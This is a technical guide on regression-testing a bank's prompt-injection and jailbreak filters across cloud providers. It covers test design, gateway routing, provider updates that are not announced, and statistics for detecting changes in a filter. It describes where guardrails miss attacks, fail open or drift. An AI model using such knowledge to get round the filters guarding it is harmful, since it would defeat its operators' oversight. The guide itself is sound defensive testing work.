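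EICAR offers the same file in four forms: as a program, under another name, inside a compressed archive, and inside an archive within an archive. A scanner may catch it in one form and miss it in another. Some checks cover a particular delivery route, such as AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware*, which tries to download the file as soon as someone opens the page.

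The bank can do the same with one obvious attack that its filter has always flagged. It sends the attack as a customer's message, in an uploaded document, in an email and in a tool result, and repeats this for any backup region or model. It also sends a harmless prompt by each route, because a broken gateway that rejects everything would otherwise pass the test.

The test prompt has to be a prompt attack, because missing tags disable only Bedrock's prompt-attack filter.

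A normal answer to a harmless prompt doesn't prove that the filter checked the prompt. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, can continue processing requests without Model Armor when it is unavailable. The tester therefore has to confirm in the logs that the check ran.

Passing this test proves little else. AMTSO points out that detecting the EICAR file doesn't show that a scanner has the right settings or recognises any real virus. Antivirus products also often treat the file differently from real malware. One real virus began with the same characters as the EICAR file, and many products mistook it for the harmless test. The bank should therefore never make an exception in the gateway for its test prompt, for example to suppress alerts, because an attacker could copy the prompt.

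### Testing the verdicts through the real gateway

In the verdict test, the bank sends all 1,500 prompts through its real gateway, in the format the application uses. The gateway may add the bank's instructions, tag the customer's text, split a long document or leave out a tool result. Any of these can change the verdict, as the system prompt did in Palit and Woods's test.

OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set* describes how CRS developers also test the complete path, using a program that sends each request to a running web server with the firewall in place. The same rules can give different results on another server because the firewall engines aren't fully compatible.

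A second run, directly against the guardrail service, helps to locate faults. Promptfoo notes that Vertex AI doesn't report which Model Armor filter blocked a prompt, while Model Armor's own interface does. Comparing the two runs prompt by prompt narrows down the cause:

| Direct call to the filter | Through the gateway | Likely explanation for an attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged and blocked | Everything works |
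| Flagged | Flagged but not blocked | Detect-only mode, or the application ignores the verdict |
| Flagged | Not flagged | The gateway omits, splits or labels the text wrongly |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | The filter misses the attack |
| Not flagged | Blocked | Another filter blocks it, or the added context changes the verdict |

### Testing the whole system

The third test measures the attack success rate. Every attack needs a goal that a program can check, such as a particular word in the answer or a payment to the wrong account. The bank should run this test on a copy of the system with invented customers, because a successful attack might otherwise move real money.

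The same prompt can produce different answers, so one run isn't enough. If the bank runs each attack five times, an attack that succeeds once has a 20% success rate, and a customer who can retry it will probably succeed. The bank should record the individual runs as well as the average.

This test can't replace the verdict test, because a model that refuses nearly every attack would hide a filter that had stopped working. The bank might find out only after switching to a less cautious model. Running the test again in detect-only mode shows how much the bank depends on the filter and what could happen if the gateway fails open during an outage.

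### What to record

The bank should hold as much as possible constant between runs and record the rest:

| Item | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| Guardrail settings | Test a numbered version and record the number |
| Provider's filter | Choose a fixed version if the service offers one; record the version in each response |
| Tier and threshold | Keep them constant and record them |
| Region | Keep it constant if possible; record where the check ran if the provider reports it |
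| Request format | Save the request exactly as the gateway sends it |
| Test program | Keep the same version, or rerun the previous test after an update |
| Raw verdict | Save the full response, with every score and the name of each filter that intervened |
| Errors | Record each error, timeout and retry |
| Time | Record the start of the run and the delay for each prompt |

AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the guardrail's working draft. The bank should test the snapshot, because a colleague could edit the draft during a run. The test program can create the snapshot automatically through the interface documented in AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* and attach a description noting which run it belongs to.

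Howe also advises using the version of the test program that the CRS developers use, because a different version can make tests fail even though the firewall works. An update to the bank's own test program could cause the same problem if it changes how the program reads verdicts.

### Errors and timeouts

A check that ends in an error has produced no verdict, so the tester shouldn't count it as either a catch or a miss. Suppose the filter flags 35 of the 100 long documents and passes 50, and the other 15 checks time out. The detection rate depends on what the tester does with those 15:

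| Treatment of the 15 timeouts | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as missed attacks | 35% |
| Left out | 41% |
| Counted as caught, because the gateway blocked the documents | 50% |

The bank should report all three counts (35 flagged, 50 passed and 15 without a verdict). It could also treat a run as invalid and repeat it if more than 1% of the prompts in any group end without a verdict. Retrying a failed check is reasonable as long as the log keeps the first failure, because a customer's request may get only one attempt.

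Promptfoo treats a partial, failed or skipped Model Armor check as indeterminate, even if the response looks normal. Promptfoo also warns that a tester who discards errors would discard successful blocks, because its program handles a Model Armor block in Vertex AI as an ordinary provider error.

### Rules for release

The bank should set its release rules before it sees the results. It could choose 40 of the 500 attacks and require the filter to flag them and the gateway to block them every time. These would include attacks from past incidents and attempts to misuse the payment tool. The current filter should already catch each of the 40 reliably. If the list included an attack that the filter had never caught, no release would pass.

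Dangerous attacks that the filter can't catch belong on a separate list of known misses, each with the other defence that is supposed to stop it. CRS's test program has a comparable list of tests to ignore, and the example in OWASP CRS includes a short reason beside each one.

The bank also needs a limit for each group, because an overall rate can rise while one group gets much worse. These invented results show how:

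| Group | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English jailbreaks | 92 | 96 | +4 |
| English injections | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| Spanish injections | 78 | 62 | −16 |
| Short documents | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Long documents | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| All 500 attacks | 360 | 366 | +6 |

If the bank allows no group to lose more than five attacks, this release fails, even though the filter catches more attacks overall than before. The limit of five reflects how much loss the bank will accept and does not come from a statistical test.

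For harmless prompts, the bank should count new false alarms instead of comparing totals. If ten old false alarms disappear and ten new ones appear, the false-positive rate stays the same, but ten kinds of message that used to get through are now blocked. A sensible limit would be three new false alarms among the look-alikes and documents, and none among the 500 ordinary messages. One in 500 is 0.2%, which would mean about 200 blocked prompts a day if the same rate applied to 100,000 harmless prompts a day.

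When a release breaks a rule, someone has to read the prompts whose verdicts changed, because the new verdict may be right and the label wrong. If the bank releases anyway, it should record who accepted the exception and when it expires.

### When to run the tests

The connection test uses only a few prompts per route, so the bank can run it after every deployment and every hour in between. The bank should run the 1,500 prompts whenever it changes the guardrail, gateway, system prompt, model or region. AWS recommends running standard sets of harmless and attack prompts at every configuration change or release. CRS runs its test suite automatically as part of its development process.

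The bank also needs to run the set on a regular schedule, perhaps once a week, because the provider can change the filter when the bank has changed nothing. Badagi and colleagues argue that a single passing run is weak evidence, and that steady results over several weeks are much stronger. This is true of evidence that the filter is stable, but repeated runs don't test any prompts beyond the same 1,500.

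The filter checks cost little. If the long documents average 40,000 characters, the whole set is about 10,100 billing units of 1,000 characters. At the prices in Wavestone's benchmark, that is about $4 a run with Microsoft. Testing the whole system costs more because the bank also pays for the model, so it might run those tests only before releases and once a month.

### Adding and retiring prompts

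When an attack gets past the filter in real use, the bank should add it to the set, after removing personal data and having two people check the label. Adding missed attacks lowers the measured detection rate even if the filter hasn't changed. If the filter catches 360 of 500 attacks and the bank adds 20 that it missed, the rate falls from 72% to 69%.

To keep results comparable, the bank can freeze each version of the set and save additions for the next one, released perhaps twice a year. On the day it switches versions, it runs both against the same filter, so any difference in results comes from the prompts. To compare results over longer periods, it can recalculate them using only the prompts that both versions contain.

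The bank should retire a prompt if its label was wrong, if it contains private data or if the assistant no longer has the feature it targets. It shouldn't retire a prompt just because the filter always catches it, since the set exists to show when the filter starts missing prompts it used to catch. The bank should keep a retired prompt's ID and old results, and record why it was retired. If the prompt contains private data, the bank should also delete its text.

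Exceptions in the filter need their own tests. A CRS exclusion stops a rule from blocking certain legitimate requests. For each exclusion, Howe recommends one test to check that the false alarm stays fixed and others to check that the exclusion doesn't let through more than its author intended. Suppose the bank stops checking its own policy manual because the filter keeps flagging it. The bank should add a page of the manual to the harmless prompts, then plant attacks in customers' emails and uploaded documents to confirm that the filter still checks those.

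### Why tuning on the set spoils it

The bank should choose thresholds on a separate collection, because choosing them on the regression set would inflate the score, as it did for Neves and colleagues. Adding a keyword rule for each missed attack is worse, because the score can reach 100% while slightly reworded versions still get through. One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't adjust the filter write a variation of each missed attack and keep it from the people who do.

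If the bank reports a missed attack to Microsoft and the filter later catches it, Microsoft may have improved its detection of similar attacks or only of that prompt. The bank should still report missed attacks and record the date of each report, so that it can interpret later changes in its test results.

### A fresh set for each round

Even a set that nobody tunes on goes out of date as attackers move on to new prompts. Piet and colleagues measured this with jailbreaks from 2023, most of them from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. For each day from late February to December, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random, weighting half the draws towards those with the most votes overall and half towards those gaining votes fastest. They added the relabelled jailbreaks from the public collection and 19,650 harmless prompts from the same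 months.

They then trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A tester who reran a fixed set of jailbreaks from the first month would have seen no decline, because an unchanged detector gives the same verdicts on the same prompts.

Regular updates prevented most of the loss. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, while one that Piet and colleagues retrained every week caught 99.7%. The retrained detector did equally well whether the labels for new prompts came from people or from its own verdicts. It could learn from its own verdicts because the jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues expect this method to fail against a completely new kind of attack.

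The 5.5% doesn't predict how quickly a cloud filter will fall behind. The study covers only single messages with general-purpose jailbreaks, estimates their popularity from votes, and assumes attackers don't adapt to the detector.

The bank can't retrain Prompt Shields or Model Armor, but it can test whether the provider is keeping up with new attacks. Every three months, it could collect 20 new attacks for each of the five groups and 200 new harmless prompts. The people who choose them shouldn't know which older attacks the filter missed, and should use only material that has appeared since the previous round. The new examples need the same label and near-duplicate checks as the fixed set.

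A lower score on the fresh set can mean the filter has got worse or the new attacks are harder. Suppose the filter catches 70 of 100 new attacks in one round and 60 of another 100 in the next. The bank can rerun the first 100. If the filter catches the same 70 again, the second 100 are harder for it. If it now catches only 60 of the first 100, something has changed in the filter, its settings or the gateway. After the rerun, the bank can move the most useful prompts into the next version of the fixed set.

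## How can a real change in the filter be told from chance?

Suppose the bank's filter flagged 450 of the 500 attacks last month and flags 440 today. The provider may have changed the filter, someone may have changed the bank's gateway, or the verdicts may vary from one run to the next. The totals can't show which happened, so the bank has to compare the runs prompt by prompt.

### Changes that providers don't announce

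Providers can change a hosted AI system without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent updates" for undisclosed changes that materially affect what users see. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts, even if the language model behind it stays the same.

One paper scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what an outsider can learn from public documents and ordinary API calls. All nine give their models version names, and eight keep a public log of changes, but the logs mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four companies (the paper gives both figures) document changes in how an existing version behaves, and two point out changes that affect safety. None gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering a call is the one described in the company's safety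 report.

The study shows that an unchanged name is weak evidence of an unchanged system. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The study covers language models, so it doesn't measure how often AWS, Microsoft or Google changes a guardrail filter. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed model by a code computed from its contents, which lets customers confirm that today's model is identical to the one they tested. Other providers could presumably offer something similar.

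*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) found that changes to a hosted classifier can undermine research. Researchers had compared language models using Perspective API, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, but its makers frequently retrained it. The distribution of scores shifted significantly, and testing the same models at different times led to different conclusions. A newer model could therefore appear less toxic than an older one partly because a different version of the service had scored it.

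### What the three clouds promise

Of the three, only Google lets customers choose a version of the filter itself, an option it introduced on 25 May 2026. Before that, it changed the filter for everyone, as it did on 31 March, when it aimed to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. According to Google Cloud, responses now carry a warning 30 days before Google retires a version. Customers can't choose a version of the filters for personal data and malicious links.

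The same label can also refer to different versions in different regions. When Google moved the "Stable" label to version 3 on 18 September 2026, it left Seoul on version 1 and moved Melbourne a week later, according to Google Cloud's release notes. A bank that uses "Stable" and switches to a backup region in Seoul would get a different filter.

A version number does not guarantee that the filter stays the same either, as the November update to version 4 showed. Google Cloud describes its updates in phrases such as "higher recall" (a higher detection rate) and gives no figures.

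Bedrock customers can freeze their own settings, but not the underlying filter. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, AWS upgraded the Standard tier's prompt-attack filter on 19 November 2025 to handle code better, "without requiring changes to existing configurations". A customer who had frozen a guardrail version could still have received different verdicts on prompts containing code. AWS publicised the upgrade in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), but it would still count as silent under the stricter of Abraham and Bucknall's two definitions, because AWS gave a date and no version.

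AWS says that choosing a tier lets customers decide when to adopt new capabilities and when to maintain consistency. The November upgrade took place within the Standard tier, so choosing a tier wouldn't have let a Standard customer postpone it. The newer checking interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, has no guardrail versions.

Microsoft says it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields as new kinds of attack appear, and its guides describe no way to stay on an older version. One customer's experience with a different Microsoft filter, which checks for harmful content, suggests how such changes can look to users. In *Updates to content filtering*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) reported that in July the filter flagged a prompt containing an incident report for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. In August, the same prompt got through every time with the same model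 and settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft has no public changelog for the filter and doesn't announce every update.

### A change on these prompts, or on attacks in general?

If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, the bank doesn't need statistics to recognise a change. When an attack that the filter flagged last month gets through today, something between the test program and the verdict must have changed. The bank still has to find out whether the filter, the settings or the gateway changed.

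The bank needs statistics to draw conclusions about attacks outside the set, because the 500 attacks are only a sample. If an update makes the filter miss ten attacks it used to block, the filter might be worse against similar attacks (those from the same sources, chosen in the same way), or it might now block as many others that it used to miss.

### When the same prompt gets different verdicts

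Donoher's prompt got different verdicts even before the apparent change. The filter may have been inconsistent, or it may have been reacting to variation in the model's answers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) lists determinism, or giving the same output for the same input, among the main challenges for moderation systems that use language models.

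The bank can measure how much the verdicts vary by sending the whole set ten times on one day, which would cost about $40 with Microsoft. Ten identical verdicts don't prove that a prompt is stable, because a prompt with a 10% chance of getting the other verdict on each run would still get ten identical verdicts 35% of the time. But if each of the 500 attacks gets the same verdict all ten times, unstable prompts must be rare.

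Unstable prompts matter because they look like changes in the filter. If the filter flags a prompt with probability *p* on each run, the chance that two runs disagree is:

chance of different verdicts = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A prompt that is flagged 60% of the time has a 48% chance of getting different verdicts in two runs. If 20 of the bank's 500 attacks each have a 50% chance of being flagged, about ten verdicts will differ between any two runs even if nobody has changed anything. On average, five will look like losses and five like gains.

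Taking the majority verdict of five runs removes most of this noise. If the filter flags an attack 90% of the time, a single run misses it 10% of the time, but the majority verdict misses it less than 1% of the time. The method doesn't help with a prompt that the filter flags half the time. For those few prompts, the bank can record how often the filter flags each one and compare the rates before and after.

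Repeating a prompt can also reveal a change. If Donoher's prompt still had a 60% chance of being flagged on each run, it would pass five times in a row only about 1% of the time.

### The share of changed verdicts

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system that uses a language model. Applied to a filter, it is:

share of changed verdicts = prompts with different verdicts from the two versions ÷ all prompts in the set

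A value above zero is not a fault in itself, because an update may correct old mistakes. It is useful for identifying the prompts that someone should read.

The measure doesn't reflect a change in the filter that doesn't change the verdict. If an attack's score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.50, the filter still flags the attack and the share stays the same, although a slightly reworded version might now get through. An operator whose service returns scores should therefore compare the scores too.

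The share of verdicts that change also depends on the mix of prompts. Abbas and colleagues define it for the requests a system receives in use and estimate it on the regression set, but the bank's set has a much higher proportion of attacks than its traffic. If an update changes 10 verdicts among the set's 500 attacks and 2 among its 1,000 harmless prompts, the share is 0.8%. In a day with a million requests, 100 of them attacks, the same rates would change about 2,000 verdicts, or 0.2%, nearly all on harmless requests.

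### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two results on the same items, uses only the prompts whose verdicts changed. Unlike the share of changed verdicts, it distinguishes losses from gains.

If an update made the filter neither better nor worse on attacks of this kind, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one the bank found. When losses outnumber gains:

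*p*-value = 2 × chance of at least *L* heads in *L* + *G* tosses

*L* is the number of attacks the filter no longer flags, and *G* is the number it newly flags. The formula doubles the chance because an equally uneven split in the other direction would be just as surprising. Researchers conventionally treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

A fall from 450 to 440 flagged attacks can come about in many ways. Here are two:

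| | Only losses | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged before | 450 | 450 |
| Attacks flagged after | 440 | 440 |
| No longer flagged | 10 | 25 |
| Newly flagged | 0 | 15 |
| Share of changed verdicts | 2% | 8% |
| *p*-value, McNemar's test | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| *p*-value from the totals alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If the update had no overall effect, ten losses and no gains would be as unlikely as ten heads in a row. Getting 25 losses and 15 gains would be much less surprising. Someone with only the totals would have to treat the runs as two unrelated sets of 500 attacks, and would get a p-value of 0.31 in both cases. That calculation allows for one set being harder than the other, which can't happen when both runs use the same prompts.

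The filter may have changed even if the *p*-value is 0.15. In that case 40 verdicts changed, four times as many as in the other case, which might happen if the provider had replaced the model. The test gives the bank only weak evidence of an overall decline on similar attacks. If the filter's verdicts are stable, all 25 losses are real, and someone should read those prompts.

The test is also weak for small groups. When there are no gains, it takes six losses to bring the *p*-value below 0.05. If the filter stopped catching five attacks in the Spanish group that it used to catch, the *p*-value would still be 0.06. So the bank's release limits shouldn't depend on the *p*-value, and losing an attack that the filter must always catch is unacceptable whatever the *p*-value is.

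### What a count of zero leaves open

Model Armor flagged none of the 32 attacks in LogJack, the test of instructions hidden in cloud logs. An exact confidence limit shows how high its true detection rate on such attacks could still be. For a 95% interval with a limit at each end, the upper limit after zero detections is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1 ÷ number of attacks)

A filter that catches none of 32 attacks could still have a true catch rate as high as about 11%. At that rate, it would miss all 32 only about 2.5% of the time. Prompt Shields caught one of the 32, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 16%. The test shows that both filters did badly, but not which one is worse.

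Sometimes only the worst case matters. Suppose a filter catches all 300 attacks in a test and the bank wants to know how many it might still miss. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5% at one end, so 0.05 replaces 0.025 in the formula, and the evasion rate could be as high as 1%. The same method works for false alarms:

| Prompts tested without an error | Highest error rate still plausible (one-sided 95% limit) |
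|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answers. To support a claim that a filter's false-positive rate is at most 0.01%, the bank would need about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. That is 30 times as many prompts as its regression set has.

Confidence limits are also useful when McNemar's test finds no clear difference. With 25 losses and 15 gains, the true change in the detection rate could be anything from a fall of about 4.5 percentage points to a rise of about 0.5, so "no significant change" would be a misleading summary.

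### Variants of one template

All of these calculations assume that each prompt provides separate evidence, which may not be true when prompts are repeated. In LogJack, Shah tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 attacks, five times each. The model ran no planted commands in the 160 trials, and Shah gives 2.3% as the upper limit on the rate. Repeating an attack measures how much the model varies on that attack but reveals little about a new one. For new attacks of the same kind, the upper limit is somewhere between 2.3% and 11%, the limit that 32 attacks alone would give.

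Variants of one template cause the same problem, because the filter will probably give most of them the same verdict. The correlation within a template measures how alike the verdicts are. It is 0 if one variant's verdict says nothing about another's, and 1 if all variants of a template always get the same verdict. When every template has the same number of variants:

effective number of prompts = number of prompts ÷ (1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation)

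Suppose the 500 attacks came from 50 templates with ten variants each, and the correlation were 0.5:

500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 91

The set would then give about as much information as 91 unrelated attacks. The margin of error on an 88% detection rate would be about 7 percentage points either way, instead of 3. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 500 attacks to the equivalent of 263 unrelated ones.

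McNemar's test can mislead when several attacks come from the same template. If the ten lost attacks all came from one template, the filter may have stopped detecting a single idea, which is one independent change instead of ten. The bank can allow for this by comparing the number of templates with more losses than gains to the number with more gains than losses. Ten losses from ten different templates still give a *p*-value of 0.002, while ten from one template give a *p*-value of 1.

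The bank has already removed near-duplicates from its set, but attacks by the same writer or using the same trick may still get similar verdicts. Recording the idea behind each attack lets the bank count by idea as well.

### False alarms from nightly tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the bank ran an independent test every night, it could expect about 18 false alarms a year:

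365 × 0.05 = 18.25

A nightly test can raise a false alarm by chance if the filter's verdicts vary or if the bank draws new prompts each night. If the filter always gives the same verdicts, rerunning a fixed set of prompts can't cause one. False alarms become more likely if the bank tests each of its five groups separately. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one on a given night is about 23%.

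A stricter level causes fewer false alarms but also misses more real changes. At the 0.1% level, the bank would get about one false alarm every three years, but ten losses with no gains, which has a *p*-value of 0.002, would no longer raise an alarm.

Rerunning the set is usually better. If the bank acts only when a second run also fails the test, and the two results are independent, it can expect about one false alarm a year (365 × 0.05 × 0.05). Two details matter here:

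- Both runs need a reliable baseline, such as the majority verdicts from several earlier runs. If the bank compares them with one unusual run, both will seem to show the same change.
- The second run should cover the whole set. If the bank reruns only the attacks that the filter lost, the results can only stay the same or improve, and chance variation will look like a recovery.

If the filter has missed an attack it must always catch, the bank shouldn't wait for the second run. It can switch off the assistant's payment tool while it investigates.

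Model Armor allows a more direct check, because the bank can send the same prompts to an old version and a new one on the same day. If the old version still gives the old verdicts, the change came from the new version. The bank should create a test template for each version before that version is replaced as "Stable", because Google Cloud doesn't let customers create one afterward.

### Finding the cause and responding

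The pattern of a confirmed change helps narrow down its cause. A stricter threshold raises both detection and false alarms, and a more lenient one lowers both. If the filter catches fewer attacks and also blocks more harmless prompts, moving the threshold can't explain it, but a new model or a change in the text that reaches the filter could.

Changes outside the filter's model can look like changes in it. In August 2026, Kong fixed a fault that made its guardrail plugins ignore the customer's choice of which text to check. Installing that update could change verdicts even if the version of Model Armor stayed the same. In March 2026, according to Google Cloud, Google changed how Model Armor translates non-English requests, which could affect the results for the bank's Spanish attacks. When Google raised the length limit in August, the filter could begin catching attacks in long documents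 without getting any better at recognising them.

Since 28 September 2026, Google Cloud has offered a preview feature that lets customers address false alarms by excluding particular words, phrases or patterns. Each exclusion needs its own tests.

In every case below, the bank should first compare a direct call to the filter with a call through the gateway.

| Confirmed result | Likely causes | What to check | What to do |
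|---|---|---|---|
| Detection falls, false alarms steady | Filter update; gateway leaves out or mislabels some text | Whether the losses share a group, language, length or route | Return to the previous version if possible; restrict risky tools; report the missed attacks to the provider |
| False alarms rise, detection steady | Filter update; another filter now active; the bank's own instructions now reach the filter | Which filter flagged each prompt; tags and marked blocks | Add narrow exceptions and test them; loosen the threshold only after measuring how many attacks that would let through |
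| Both rise | Stricter setting or more sensitive model | Settings, and scores if available | Weigh the extra attacks caught against the customers blocked; choose any new threshold on separate prompts |
| Both fall | More lenient setting; less text reaching the filter | Settings, tags and the number of characters checked | Restore the setting or the missing text; restrict risky tools until then |
| Detection falls and false alarms rise | New model; changed request format | Version in the response; saved copies of the requests | Return to the previous version, or treat the service as a new filter and test everything again |
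| Totals steady, but many verdicts change | New model; unstable verdicts | Repeated runs of the whole set | Read the changed prompts and apply the limits for each group |
| Only errors increase | Timeouts, quota, outage or text over the length limit | Error codes and delays for each group | Fix the cause and repeat the run before judging detection; confirm whether the gateway fails open or closed |
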